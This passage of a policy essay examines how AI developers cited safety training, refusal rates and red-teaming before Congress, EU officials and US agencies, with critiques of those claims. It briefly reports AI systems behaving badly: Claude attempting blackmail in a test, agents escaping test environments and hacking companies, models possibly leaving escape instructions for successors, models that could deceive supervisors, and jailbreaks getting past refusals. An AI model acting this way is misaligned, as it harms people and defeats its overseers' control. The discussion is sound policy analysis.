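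A refusal rate could help to support a claim that a model was safe enough, because OpenAI might decide this once the model reached a target. Combining targets with judgement is reasonable, since a model can pass a numerical test that misses its worst fault. But Altman did not name any target or say whether GPT-4 had been subject to one, so outsiders could not tell how demanding the targets were or whether OpenAI set them before it saw the results. He presented his answer as describing the current state of a process that OpenAI was still refining.

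Kennedy had also asked which evaluations OpenAI used to look for dangerous capabilities. Altman enclosed the GPT-4 system card for the Senate record and directed him to the pages on risks, evaluations and safety measures. Altman therefore gave the Senate the warning about jailbreaks in an attachment rather than in his answer.

The third use of safety training came in Altman's answer to Durbin's question about liability. Altman proposed that AI services, companies that build on them, and users should share responsibility according to the choices each controls. He suggested that a court or regulator might consider whether a developer had "developed reasonable safeguards" and whether a user had "acted to overcome such safeguards". He cited OpenAI's safety training and testing before release as examples of the kind of baseline the law should encourage.

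Under a rule like this, harmlessness training could reduce a developer's share of the blame even when it failed to prevent the harm. That would give companies a reason to invest in it, and it would be odd to treat a developer that took precautions the same as one that took none. But it is hard to decide which precautions are reasonable when developers already know that determined users can get past refusals. If a jailbreak is easy to find, the user's effort to overcome the safeguard is weak evidence of how good the safeguard was.

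Altman acknowledged that if liability rules were too lax, a company might benefit "at the expense of the overall good of society". He warned that overly restrictive rules could lead developers to censor useful answers, and that a badly designed framework might encourage them to disclose less about risks.

### Amodei on Claude 2 and biological weapons

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, appeared before the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) introduced the company through its research, beginning with constitutional AI and its early work on red-teaming. He pointed out that red-teaming featured prominently in the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies had announced the previous Friday. He said that Claude 2, which Anthropic had launched that month "after extensive testing", put many of these ideas into practice, but added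 that the company's measures were "still far from perfect".

Amodei used this research to defend building AI as well as to promote a product. In his testimony, he asked why someone who believed AI was so dangerous would build it. Part of his answer was that the best protections against powerful AI often involve powerful AI themselves, so a company at the frontier is well placed to develop safety techniques and warn others. Constitutional AI and red-teaming were evidence that Anthropic was doing that work, but they could not show that the benefits outweighed the danger of adding another competitor to the field.

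Amodei gave no refusal rate and did not repeat the launch claim that Claude 2 was twice as good as its predecessor at giving harmless responses. His most detailed evidence came from six months of work by Anthropic and biosecurity experts on whether AI could help with difficult steps in causing biological harm, including steps that require knowledge not available on Google or in textbooks. They found that existing systems could fill in some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei predicted a substantial risk that systems would be able to fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years unless developers put safeguards in place.

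Anthropic responded with extra training, based on constitutional AI, meant to make its models answer potentially harmful biology questions less often. It also built systems to identify and stop users trying to violate its policies.

Amodei said Anthropic had introduced these measures "to ensure" that its deployed system was not misused in this way, but he said only that the fine-tuning made harmful answers less likely. Training can support only the second, weaker claim. Senators had no figures showing how much less likely the answers had become. Amodei kept his account of the biology research deliberately general and offered private briefings, which is sensible for details that might help an attacker. Failure rates from before and after the fine-tuning would probably have revealed much less.

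His forecast has held up fairly well. Twenty-two months after the hearing, Anthropic conceded that it could not rule out dangerous weapons knowledge in Claude Opus 4, though that is weaker than finding that a model can supply every missing step.

Amodei recommended requiring new models to pass rigorous safety tests before release, and he accepted that this might slow AI development substantially. But he also told the senators that the science of testing AI "is in its infancy", far behind the testing of cars and aircraft. He said it was hard to learn everything bad a system might do "without broadly deploying it to users".

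This caveat also applies to Anthropic's own testing. If extensive testing before release can miss important faults, the testing of Claude 2 is good evidence that Anthropic took care but much weaker evidence that the model was safe enough. Altman had similarly admitted in May that OpenAI could not anticipate every abuse or failure of its technology, and he used this to argue for gradual release and learning from use. Amodei used the caveat to argue for public funding of research on measurement, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, overseeing the testing.

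Amodei also recognised that even if responsible developers made their own models safe, malicious groups might build a model themselves, steal one, or adapt an open-source model that had become powerful enough. However well Anthropic trained its models to refuse harmful requests, those refusals would offer no protection in these cases. This is partly why he wanted rules covering every developer and stronger security for AI models and the chips used to train them.

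### The Senate forum of December 2023

By the end of 2023, both companies were talking to senators more about what future models might be able to do. On 6 December they submitted statements to a forum on catastrophic risks from AI, one of a series organised by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, said in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023) that RLHF and constitutional AI were "already showing promise", but he saw "room for much more to make these techniques reliable with human-level systems". Training a model requires a lot of good feedback, which people may be unable to provide when they cannot properly judge the model's work. Anthropic therefore hoped to have AI systems help with supervision.

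The same approach allowed the company to automate red-teaming. Kaplan presented the larger aim of more robustly safe models as a hope and did not claim that existing training had already solved the problem. This makes his statement one of the clearest caveats a company gave senators about extending harmlessness training to more capable models.

Kaplan placed more emphasis on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September. The policy assigned models safety levels based on their potential for catastrophe and required stricter proof of safety at each higher level. Kaplan wrote that it implicitly required Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind. He was asking senators to trust a rule that Anthropic had written for itself, as well as the training it gave its models.

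Aleksander Mądry, who led OpenAI's Preparedness team, did not mention RLHF or refusal rates in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), and he mentioned red-teaming and system cards only in a list near the end. Most of the statement described the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI was still developing. He promised "rigorous capability evaluations" and thresholds that would trigger changes in how OpenAI secured, developed and deployed its models.

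A capability evaluation estimates how much a model could help with something dangerous if it did not refuse. Senators concerned about a biological attack need this estimate as well as a refusal rate, because a small failure rate matters much more if the model is capable of giving dangerous help. Mądry's statement improved on Altman's in this respect, but it described plans and gave no results. Some of the difference between the two statements is also due to the forum's subject, which included "doomsday scenarios" but not everyday harmful requests.

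### What remained in 2025 and 2026

Altman appeared before Congress in May 2025 for the first time in two years, according to Fortune (2025). The Senate Commerce Committee hearing was titled "Winning the AI Race". Altman (2025) devoted a few lines of *Testimony of Sam Altman* to safety. He said that AI would not reach its full potential unless it was safe, and that its new abilities would create new risks: "That's why we red-team relentlessly and lead the industry in transparency."

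He did not mention RLHF, give a refusal rate, or say what the red-teamers had found. His other reference to safeguards was a promise of "common-sense restrictions to prevent harm". Most of the statement covered scientific progress, the falling cost of AI, and the need for more chips and energy, including through Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project.

When Altman claimed relentless red-teaming in 2025, he assured Congress that OpenAI was careful but gave it almost nothing to check. His 2023 account was more informative, since he named the length of the testing, the risks that outside experts examined and a result. OpenAI's published evidence had improved by 2025 and included GPT-4.5's separate scores on a standard and a harder safety test, published three months before the hearing.

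The change is partly due to the hearing's subject, because witnesses tend to address what a committee asks about. Altman's priorities had also changed. In 2023 he urged the government to consider licensing the most capable models, but in 2025 he and other executives asked for a hands-off approach, which Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described as a notable shift for some of them.

Anthropic continued to emphasise safety. In June 2025 Jack Clark, its co-founder and head of policy, testified to a House committee on competition with China that winning the AI race was "a necessary but not sufficient achievement" and that the country also had to get safety right (Clark, *Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2025). Lawmakers had begun to ask about more than harmful answers, and at that hearing Representative Neal Dunn raised a test in which Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer (Mowshowitz, *Congress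 Asks Better Questions*).

In September 2025, when a congressman asked about rules for military AI, Clark (2025) began his answer in *Questions for the Record* by saying that Anthropic was committed to "responsible and safe AI systems". He said the company was building them to be "reliable, interpretable, and steerable". Kaplan had used the same three adjectives in 2023, and Chhabra (2025) used them again in *Statement for the Record* when he represented Anthropic before a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. The adjectives describe what the company is trying to build, so a refusal test could not disprove them, and lawmakers cannot use them to judge how close Anthropic has come.

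In November 2025 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) called Anthropic back to Congress, asking Amodei to testify after reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had manipulated Claude-based tools to automate substantial parts of an espionage campaign. Claude's trained refusals had not been enough to stop them. Logan Graham of Anthropic appeared at the hearing on 17 December. The official record is *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025).

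On a disclosure form for the hearing (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025), Graham said Anthropic had "detected & disrupted" the campaign. This is credit for the company's monitoring, which can work even after the model has failed to refuse. The point is fair, though detection may come too late for the first victims.

In the form's sections on government payments, Graham also disclosed agreements under which US and British government institutes test Anthropic's models before release without paying the company. Graham didn't present the agreements as an argument for Claude's safety, but they may be stronger evidence than a company's description of its own red-teaming, because the testers don't work for the company. The agreements are voluntary, so they don't give Congress the power to require a test.

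Royal Hansen, a vice president responsible for privacy, safety and security engineering, testified for Google at the hearing. In *Testimony of Royal Hansen*, Hansen (2025) said his team built the technology "to keep billions of people safe online". This statement is about Google's security work in general, not how often a chatbot refuses harmful requests.

In 2026, debate in Congress turned to who should test AI. In June, Altman urged lawmakers to fund Commerce Department testing and to reject a requirement for approval before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). Then OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies. In response, 51 House Democrats signed two letters demanding explanations and calling for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*).

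The Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, due 24 August. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that they asked whether a model had left instructions to help the next model escape its constraints. OpenAI could not answer that with a figure like Altman's 99%, because the Democrats wanted to know what agents had done when no user had made a forbidden request.

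In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including testing protocols, independent assessment and incident reporting, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The company also wanted evaluation "gates" that models would have to pass before deployment. If a government body could use such a gate to block a release, this might come close to the approval requirement that Altman opposed in June.

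## How safety measures were cited when rules were being written

When a company comments on a draft rule, it usually wants something specific, so officials' response to its safety claims can have legal consequences. If officials accept that a developer's own precautions deal with a risk, they may exempt the developer from a duty, or they may require the same precautions of everyone. OpenAI argued for an exemption in Europe in September 2022 and for licensing in the United States nine months later.

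### OpenAI's white paper on the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. Under the draft that officials were debating in 2022, the maker of a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, would have to meet requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. The system would also need a conformity assessment to check that it complied with the Act. A general-purpose language model can write a poem or rank job applicants, so it was unclear how the rules should treat its developer.

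In June 2022, three OpenAI employees discussed the EU AI Act with European Commission officials in Brussels, according to *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME report based on documents released under freedom of information rules. The employees worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that they said they were doing all they could to reduce the risks, but did not explicitly argue that OpenAI therefore deserved lighter rules.

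In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper with detailed amendments. It wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", though customers could use the language model in high-risk ways. It then described its precautions, which it called "industry-leading".

Most of these measures were usage rules and monitoring. OpenAI barred customers from especially risky uses, audited their applications, and looked more closely at proposals in fields such as law, medicine and finance. For example, it would not support using GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but might allow its use to suggest text for a job advertisement that a person would review. Because customers reached GPT-3 through OpenAI's own servers, the company could review sign-ups and stop repeated abuse. It also released products with tight restrictions, then loosened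 the restrictions as it learned how people used the products. It prohibited using its image generator, DALL-E, to make pictures of specific individuals, and had developed ways to verify that an image came from the system.

OpenAI did not mention RLHF or trained refusals, although it had already used RLHF to build InstructGPT. That training would have been weak evidence because it prioritized helpfulness over harmlessness. The white paper gave no figures for how often the other precautions caught misuse.

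The most important amendment concerned an exemption in the draft for providers of general-purpose systems. A provider could avoid the high-risk requirements by explicitly excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this would penalise companies for studying misuse, because a developer that did so would find reasons to expect it and lose the exemption, while one that ignored the risk could keep it.

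OpenAI proposed deleting that condition and exempting any provider that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse, and took "reasonable mitigation measures" against it.

The objection was sound, because red-teaming is meant to produce the kind of knowledge that would have disqualified a company from the exemption. But the original condition also had a purpose, which was to deny the exemption to a company that knew people would ignore its written ban. OpenAI proposed letting such a company keep the exemption if its precautions were reasonable, but did not specify who would judge that or how well the precautions had to work. In effect, a company could have claimed to be careful and so avoided the rules meant to establish whether its system was safe enough.

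The exemption would not have covered every application built on GPT-3. OpenAI acknowledged that it or its customers might build some that counted as high-risk and would need assessments.

OpenAI's second main request concerned the draft's requirement that such applications undergo a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification". OpenAI wanted to exclude changes made for safety, provided that nobody could reasonably expect them to harm health, safety or fundamental rights. If a provider later had reason to think a change had caused such harm, it would have to undo the change and get a new assessment before trying again. OpenAI gave the example of hate speech filters, which may need quick updates because hate speech changes as new social movements appear.

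This case is stronger than the first, because a long assessment could leave users exposed to a fault the developer already knows how to fix. Its weakness is that the developer would decide whether a change was likely to do harm, and safety changes can have side effects. An early GPT-4, for example, lectured a user who only wanted cheap cigarettes.

OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have classified systems as high-risk if their text could pass for human writing, arguing that the Act's labelling rules were enough. It asked for narrower definitions of high-risk uses in hiring and education, so that drafting exam questions for a teacher to edit would not count. But it also supported a fast process for adding newly discovered high-risk uses to the list, as well as one for removing uses that had proved safe.

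### The demonstration and the final law

OpenAI raised trained refusals with Commission officials on 31 March 2023, about two weeks after it released GPT-4. It demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features, and an employee stressed the importance of "learning by operating", another name for iterative deployment. According to the Commission's record, OpenAI said that instructions to the AI "can be adjusted in such a way that it refuses" to share information on making dangerous substances.

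Perrigo pointed out that this did not always work, because researchers had used jailbreaks to get such information from ChatGPT. The recorded statement is still true as worded, since it describes what a developer can train or instruct a model to do without giving a success rate. Similarly, officials who watch a demonstration of ChatGPT refusing a dangerous request learn that it can refuse, but little about what happens when someone tries hard to change its answer. OpenAI had warned about jailbreaks in its GPT-4 system card that month. The passages Perrigo quoted from the record don't mention them, though OpenAI may have raised them at the meeting.

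TIME asked two digital rights campaigners to read the white paper. Daniel Leufer of Access Now summarised OpenAI's message as "trust us to self-regulate", and complained that the company boasted about its safety work but refused to let legislators make that work a minimum standard. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights said that OpenAI, like many large technology companies, had used arguments about public benefit to hide a financial interest in weaker rules.

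OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for the document. The company said it had given them an overview of how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely, had commented on the draft based on that experience, and still supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

Leufer's criticism is a little too sweeping, because OpenAI did offer to make misuse assessments and mitigation a legal condition of the exemption. More importantly, he was right that OpenAI's wording would have largely left the company to judge its own work.

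The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it no longer included the amendment on human-like text. "They got what they asked for," Chander said. The text instead gave developers of "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large quantities of data, a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and measures to prevent illegal content. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported this separate category. Legislators had also added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions, which Leufer said "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

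That sequence doesn't show that the white paper changed the law. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same treatment of general-purpose systems, and ChatGPT's success had changed the debate in the meantime.

The final AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, kept separate rules for general-purpose models and an exemption for some uses that don't materially influence a decision. OpenAI had largely avoided the high-risk label for its general-purpose models, but the Act required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents and to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing. OpenAI had cited such testing as evidence of good practice.

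### Comments to the US Commerce Department

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a branch of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on how policy could make AI developers accountable. It said it wanted measures that would give outsiders "reliable evidence" that AI systems were legal, effective, ethical and safe (NTIA, 2023). It received more than 1,400 comments.

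OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) cited much of the same safety work as Altman's Senate testimony the month before. The company described its system cards, its internal and external red-teaming, and automated tests of how readily its models produced erotic, hateful or self-harm content. It said the test results helped it decide which version of a model to deploy.

OpenAI discussed trained refusals in its comment under the heading of usage policies. It said it took steps "to limit" harmful use by teaching models to refuse certain requests, and also used automated detection, human reviewers, warnings and bans. It did not repeat the 99% refusal rate that Altman had given senators or the 82% reduction from the GPT-4 launch. The comment was therefore more cautious than the testimony, but it gave officials no results to examine. OpenAI said that independent assessments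 "may be increasingly valuable" as models improved, and raised unresolved questions about how to choose assessors and what standards they should apply.

In its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), Anthropic was more open about what its tests could not show. It used red-teaming to find and reduce its models' faults, but warned that red-teamers' failure to extract dangerous information "does not necessarily mean that such vulnerabilities do not exist". It also had crowdworkers compare models' answers and turned their choices into ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, though it wrote that it was not clear these were the best characteristics to test for. Such ratings also only compare models with one another, so they can support a claim of improvement but can't show that any model is safe enough.

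Anthropic warned the Commerce Department that RealToxicityPrompts relies on an automated toxicity classifier that often raises false alarms and can be biased, for example by flagging harmless text in African American Vernacular English. This warning applies to GPT-4's result on the test, which OpenAI had published three months earlier. GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Classifier errors probably don't explain all of that improvement, but they make the exact rates less reliable than two decimal places suggest.

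Later that year, Anthropic made a similar case to the British government. In *Red teaming and model evaluations*, the company took credit for investing in red-teaming and for sharing a dataset that people had downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. It also stressed that reliable evaluations were difficult to build.

Google also cited its AI principles, risk assessments and fairness evaluations, and Microsoft cited its impact assessments, red-teaming and extra oversight of high-risk systems, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA's Call For Accountability*. Microsoft wanted government licensing, while Google preferred to spread oversight across existing agencies, with technical guidance from NIST. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, called Google's approach a "hub-and-spoke model", according to OnMSFT's *Google suggests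 a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI*.

The Commerce Department published its conclusions in March 2024 in the *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*. Goodman (2024), its principal author, wrote that companies putting AI systems into the world "should be responsible for proving that those systems perform as claimed". She valued companies' assessments of their own systems, partly because their staff have the best access to relevant information, but treated them as a starting point. She wrote that audits should at least be able to check developers' claims about performance and limitations, and that some high-risk systems should face mandatory independent evaluation, in certain cases before release.

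Goodman also warned of "audit-washing", in which a company uses an audit with weak criteria to misrepresent a system's performance or risks. The recommendations were addressed to federal agencies and did not themselves bind any developer, but the department had read the companies' accounts of their safety work and concluded that outsiders should be able to verify them.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

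In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to government, which included red-teaming their systems. Most already did this internally, according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. All seven now also promised to let outside experts test systems before release.

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised that their red-teaming would cover certain risks with "significant attention": biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, tool use and control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. They also promised to publish reports on significant new releases, with their safety evaluations and the results of adversarial tests used to judge whether a model was fit to deploy.

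Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than any then available. The document listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the existing models. The promise on red-teaming therefore did not cover the products people were already using. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than each company's own most advanced one.

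The White House wrote in the document's introduction that companies "have a duty to make sure their products are safe" before release, but the companies made a weaker promise. They agreed to test their systems, with no minimum amount of testing and no result that would stop a launch, so a company could keep its promise in full and still release an unsafe product. The companies acknowledged that systems might still have weaknesses "even after robust red-teaming", and agreed to offer rewards to outsiders who reported them or to include AI in their existing reward schemes.

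Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how much public evidence there was that companies had kept their promises. By then Apple had joined, bringing the total to 16 companies. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

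The average score was 53%. Red-teaming did worse, at 35%, and six companies had no public evidence of any. The results for the seven original signatories varied a good deal:

| Company | Internal red-teaming | External red-teaming | All listed risks covered | Score on all 30 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 83% |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 80% |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | 77% |
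| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | 73% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 67% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Inflection | No | No | No | 37% |

A "no" in the table means that Wang and colleagues found too little public evidence that a company had kept its promise. It does not mean the company broke it, since the companies had agreed to publish proof only in the commitment on public reporting. Some of the later signatories largely did not develop models, so parts of the commitments made little sense for them.

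Those explanations don't cover every gap. Google and Meta earned points for red-teaming but not for publishing the results of adversarial tests used to decide whether a model was fit to deploy, which the companies had promised to report.

The scores can't show whether the commitments changed anything either, since many of the companies were red-teaming before they signed. They also don't measure how good the red-teaming was. The researchers gave credit for meeting a minimum standard, and complained that the commitments never specified how much red-teaming was enough. OpenAI's and Anthropic's full marks are good evidence that both companies ran the kind of exercise they had promised, but reveal little about how safe the resulting models were.

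Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI and Anthropic a point for sharing safety information with the government because both had signed agreements that let the US government's AI Safety Institute test their models directly. Executives' testimony to Congress did not count as sharing safety information.

### Safety work as an argument for stricter rules

Developers also used their safety work to argue for obligations on themselves. Anthropic's comment to the Commerce Department is the clearest example, because the company argued from the weaknesses of its own methods. Anthropic said that no robust and comprehensive process existed for evaluating even existing systems, and asked the government to make external red-teaming a condition of releasing advanced ones. It also wanted developers to report large training runs in advance. Under its proposal, a developer would have to halt deployment if a model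 crossed an agreed risk threshold and its safeguards were not good enough.

Anthropic attached conditions. The government would first have to help build good outside testers, because almost everyone with red-teaming expertise worked for AI companies. Developers should be able to keep some evaluation results from the public to protect trade secrets. Anthropic also opposed making developers solely liable for harm, much as Altman did in his written answers to senators that month.

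In its own comment, OpenAI supported licences for future generations of the most capable models and compared them to licences in aviation and drug manufacturing. To get one, a developer might have to assess risks before release and adopt the best available safeguards. That July, Microsoft (2023) also pledged to support licensing for highly capable models. In written testimony in September, its president, Brad Smith (2023), welcomed much of a bipartisan Senate proposal for regulating AI and asked Congress to consider requiring "safety brakes" on such models when they help run critical infrastructure.

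These proposals complicate the accusation that developers cited safety only to avoid regulation, because a company with that sole aim would probably not have asked for a regulator that could refuse it a licence.

Licensing can also benefit established companies. Several commenters told the Commerce Department that licensing would make it harder for newcomers to enter the market, and Goodman quoted one, the start-up advocacy group Engine, which feared a "regulatory moat" around large companies. OpenAI and Microsoft already had red-teamers, lawyers and safety reports, so requirements based on those practices would cost them less than they would cost a small rival. A company can support licensing for both safety and commercial reasons, and a rule that helps it commercially may still reduce risk.

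OpenAI wanted licences for models likely to be more capable than "models previously shown to be safe". That phrase implies that somebody had already shown earlier models to be safe, but OpenAI did not say who would judge this or what evidence would be enough. Like the White House commitments, its proposal would have placed the heaviest obligations on models that nobody was yet selling.

In 2023 there was a reasonable case for focusing regulation on future models, because the companies believed those would pose the gravest dangers. This focus also let OpenAI support strict regulation in Washington without contradicting its request in Brussels to keep GPT-3 out of the high-risk category. But for products already on the market, the public would still have depended mainly on existing law and the company's precautions.

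### Submissions in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 developers could cite government testing as well as their own. In comments that March on the White House's planned AI Action Plan, Anthropic urged the government to build up its capacity to test models for national security risks. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would give participating companies relief from state AI laws. In August it asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to have the state treat developers as compliant if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

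In its requests, as in its 2022 white paper, OpenAI wanted safety work to count in place of a legal requirement. But a federal testing agreement lets officials examine a model themselves, which the European exemption would not have done. Whether the agreement is an adequate substitute depends on what the testers can see and whether they can act on a bad result, and a voluntary agreement need not give them the power to stop a release.

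In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing and independent assessment, moving closer to what Anthropic had requested three years earlier. The same month, developers again made voluntary promises in a new White House accord, under which six companies later agreed to hire outside auditors.

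## The charge that the claims promised more than the training delivers

Critics of these claims make a technical argument and a political one. The technical argument is that RLHF and similar methods make harmful answers rarer but leave the model able to produce them and don't reveal its goals, so good behaviour today is weak evidence about how more capable systems will behave. The political argument is that talking about red-teaming and refusals wins developers trust and lets them define safety for themselves. Either argument can be accepted without the other, since a company could use sound training as a lobbying tool or describe flawed training in good faith.

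### What the training leaves in place

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the technical argument to senators on 25 July 2023, at the hearing where Amodei described Anthropic's training against biological misuse. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) began by crediting RLHF with reducing the frequency of harmful answers, "although not to zero". Without it, he wrote, ChatGPT would be prone to making racist remarks, advising people on suicide and helping with bioweapons.

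He made the rest of the argument in several parts of his testimony. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. RLHF rewards a model only for the answers it gives.
2. This makes harmful answers less frequent, but the model can still produce them.
3. Nobody understands a model's internal workings well enough to tell what objectives it has acquired.
4. Models with different objectives could give equally good answers in tests, then behave differently in unfamiliar situations or once they are capable enough to resist human control.
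5. Conclusion: good answers in tests do not establish that a model is safe in unfamiliar situations, or that the same training will keep a more capable model safe.

The first premise just describes the training method, and developers' own results support the second. OpenAI tested GPT-4o's knowledge of biology using a version that did not refuse requests, which would have been pointless if training had erased that knowledge.

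A small failure rate matters most when someone can keep trying. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, a person who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Real attempts are not independent. A model that refuses a request will probably refuse a close copy of it, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than this estimate implies. Still, the calculation shows why a 99% refusal rate is more reassuring about casual users than about determined ones.

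Russell cited an experiment with students at MIT in which chatbots, within an hour, suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and named DNA suppliers that were unlikely to screen orders. The researchers concluded that training that relied heavily on RLHF was not enough to keep such expertise from malicious people. The experiment is good evidence that refusals failed, but it doesn't show that the students could have made a pathogen. Amodei gave a more cautious assessment at the same hearing.

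For the third premise, Russell argued that a language model learns by imitating human writing, and because people write to persuade, sell or win someone's affection, the model may pick up those goals too. His example was an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, built on a pre-release GPT-4, which kept declaring its love for a New York Times journalist while he tried to talk about garden rakes. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts.

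That example doesn't prove that the chatbot had a goal. A program that had merely learned how romantic dialogue tends to continue might have produced the same text, and Russell wrote only that models "may be" forming objectives. But the premise requires only that nobody could say what was driving the behaviour, which Microsoft dealt with by cutting conversations short.

The fourth premise is the most disputable. Russell pointed to Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. An average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play. Years of ordinary games might never have exposed this weakness. The example shows that test results can fail to carry over to new conditions, but it is weaker evidence about the programs' objectives, because their objective was still to win. A defender of current methods could accept the first three premises and reply that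 wider testing will steadily reduce the number of unfamiliar situations.

William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, told senators in September 2024 that supervisors reward current models "when they appear to be doing the right thing" (Hendrix's transcript, Tech Policy Press, 2024). A weak model can't fool the people rating it, so when its behaviour appears right, it mostly is. But a model that could manipulate its supervisors, or hide misbehaviour until after release, would earn the same rewards as an honest one, and more tests of the same kind would not distinguish them.

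If the argument is sound, it counts most against the claim that existing methods will keep future systems safe. It also weakens the claim that a product is safe enough for uses where one failure could be catastrophic. It does not affect the claim that a developer took care, and Russell openly accepted the claim of improvement.

Developers seldom made the claim about future systems outright. Kaplan told the Senate that Anthropic's techniques needed much more work before they would be reliable with human-level systems. Russell and Anthropic were therefore fairly close on the technical point in 2023, but they differed about what should follow from it. Russell wanted developers to prove that a system met safety criteria before selling it, and said "so be it" if they couldn't.

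Some of his language was stronger than his argument. He called RLHF and constitutional AI "highly porous" and, comparing them with the safety designs of nuclear plants, wrote that they "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently". Most of a chatbot's bad answers do far less harm than that comparison suggests. Elsewhere in the testimony he listed both methods among the research directions that might lead to systems that are safe by design, so he had not dismissed them.

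Russell also raised a problem with caveats. He credited OpenAI for advising users of its models to consider "avoiding high-stakes uses altogether", but pointed out that this leaves safety to users, many of whom may not care much whether other people are harmed. A warning about jailbreaks helps a hospital decide whether to buy a chatbot, but it doesn't protect people from someone who reads the same warning and wants to use the jailbreak to harm them.

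### Who decides what counts as safe

The political argument starts from developers' control over their own tests. If no law sets a standard, the public learns how safe a chatbot is mainly from the company selling it. Publishing a refusal rate gives people information, but it also presents the developer as the natural judge of how safe its chatbot is.

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, looked for this pattern in 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "safety", and took the top 25 results from each. By July 2025 they had 38 updates, 28 opinion or perspective pieces and 9 help or research documents. They then used critical discourse analysis, a close-reading method that examines how language gives some people authority and makes certain arrangements seem normal. Two of them developed a list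 of codes for recurring themes, and one of the two applied it to the whole set.

They found that the companies spoke freely about responsibility, dividing it among themselves, governments and users, but rarely said who would face consequences when a model caused harm. The companies invited collaboration while asking for limits on regulation. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible", and Google recommended caution about changing liability law. All three described safety as a process that never ends. OpenAI wrote, for example, that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab".

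De and colleagues concluded that such language leaves room for failure while letting the companies keep the power to set priorities. They argued that comparisons with aircraft testing and nuclear monitoring add to the companies' authority. These comparisons are awkward for developers because aircraft makers and nuclear operators answer to regulators who can stop them.

The study has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledged. They read only public documents from three companies, so they could not see how staff made decisions. Their readings are interpretations, and they did not test how the documents affected anyone or check whether the companies' statements were true. They also picked documents by search ranking, so the set does not reliably show how often each theme appears in everything the companies publish.

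The interpretation by De and colleagues is also hard to test, because it counts both confidence and modesty as bids for power. When OpenAI admits that it can't foresee every misuse, they treat the admission as a way to excuse failures in advance. Yet if the company had left it out, a critic could fairly have accused it of overclaiming. Google likewise wrote that leaving some of the most transformative decisions to companies would be undemocratic, and the researchers read this as a way of strengthening its authority over everything else. Their finding about accountability is stronger, because anyone can search the documents for a statement of who is held accountable.

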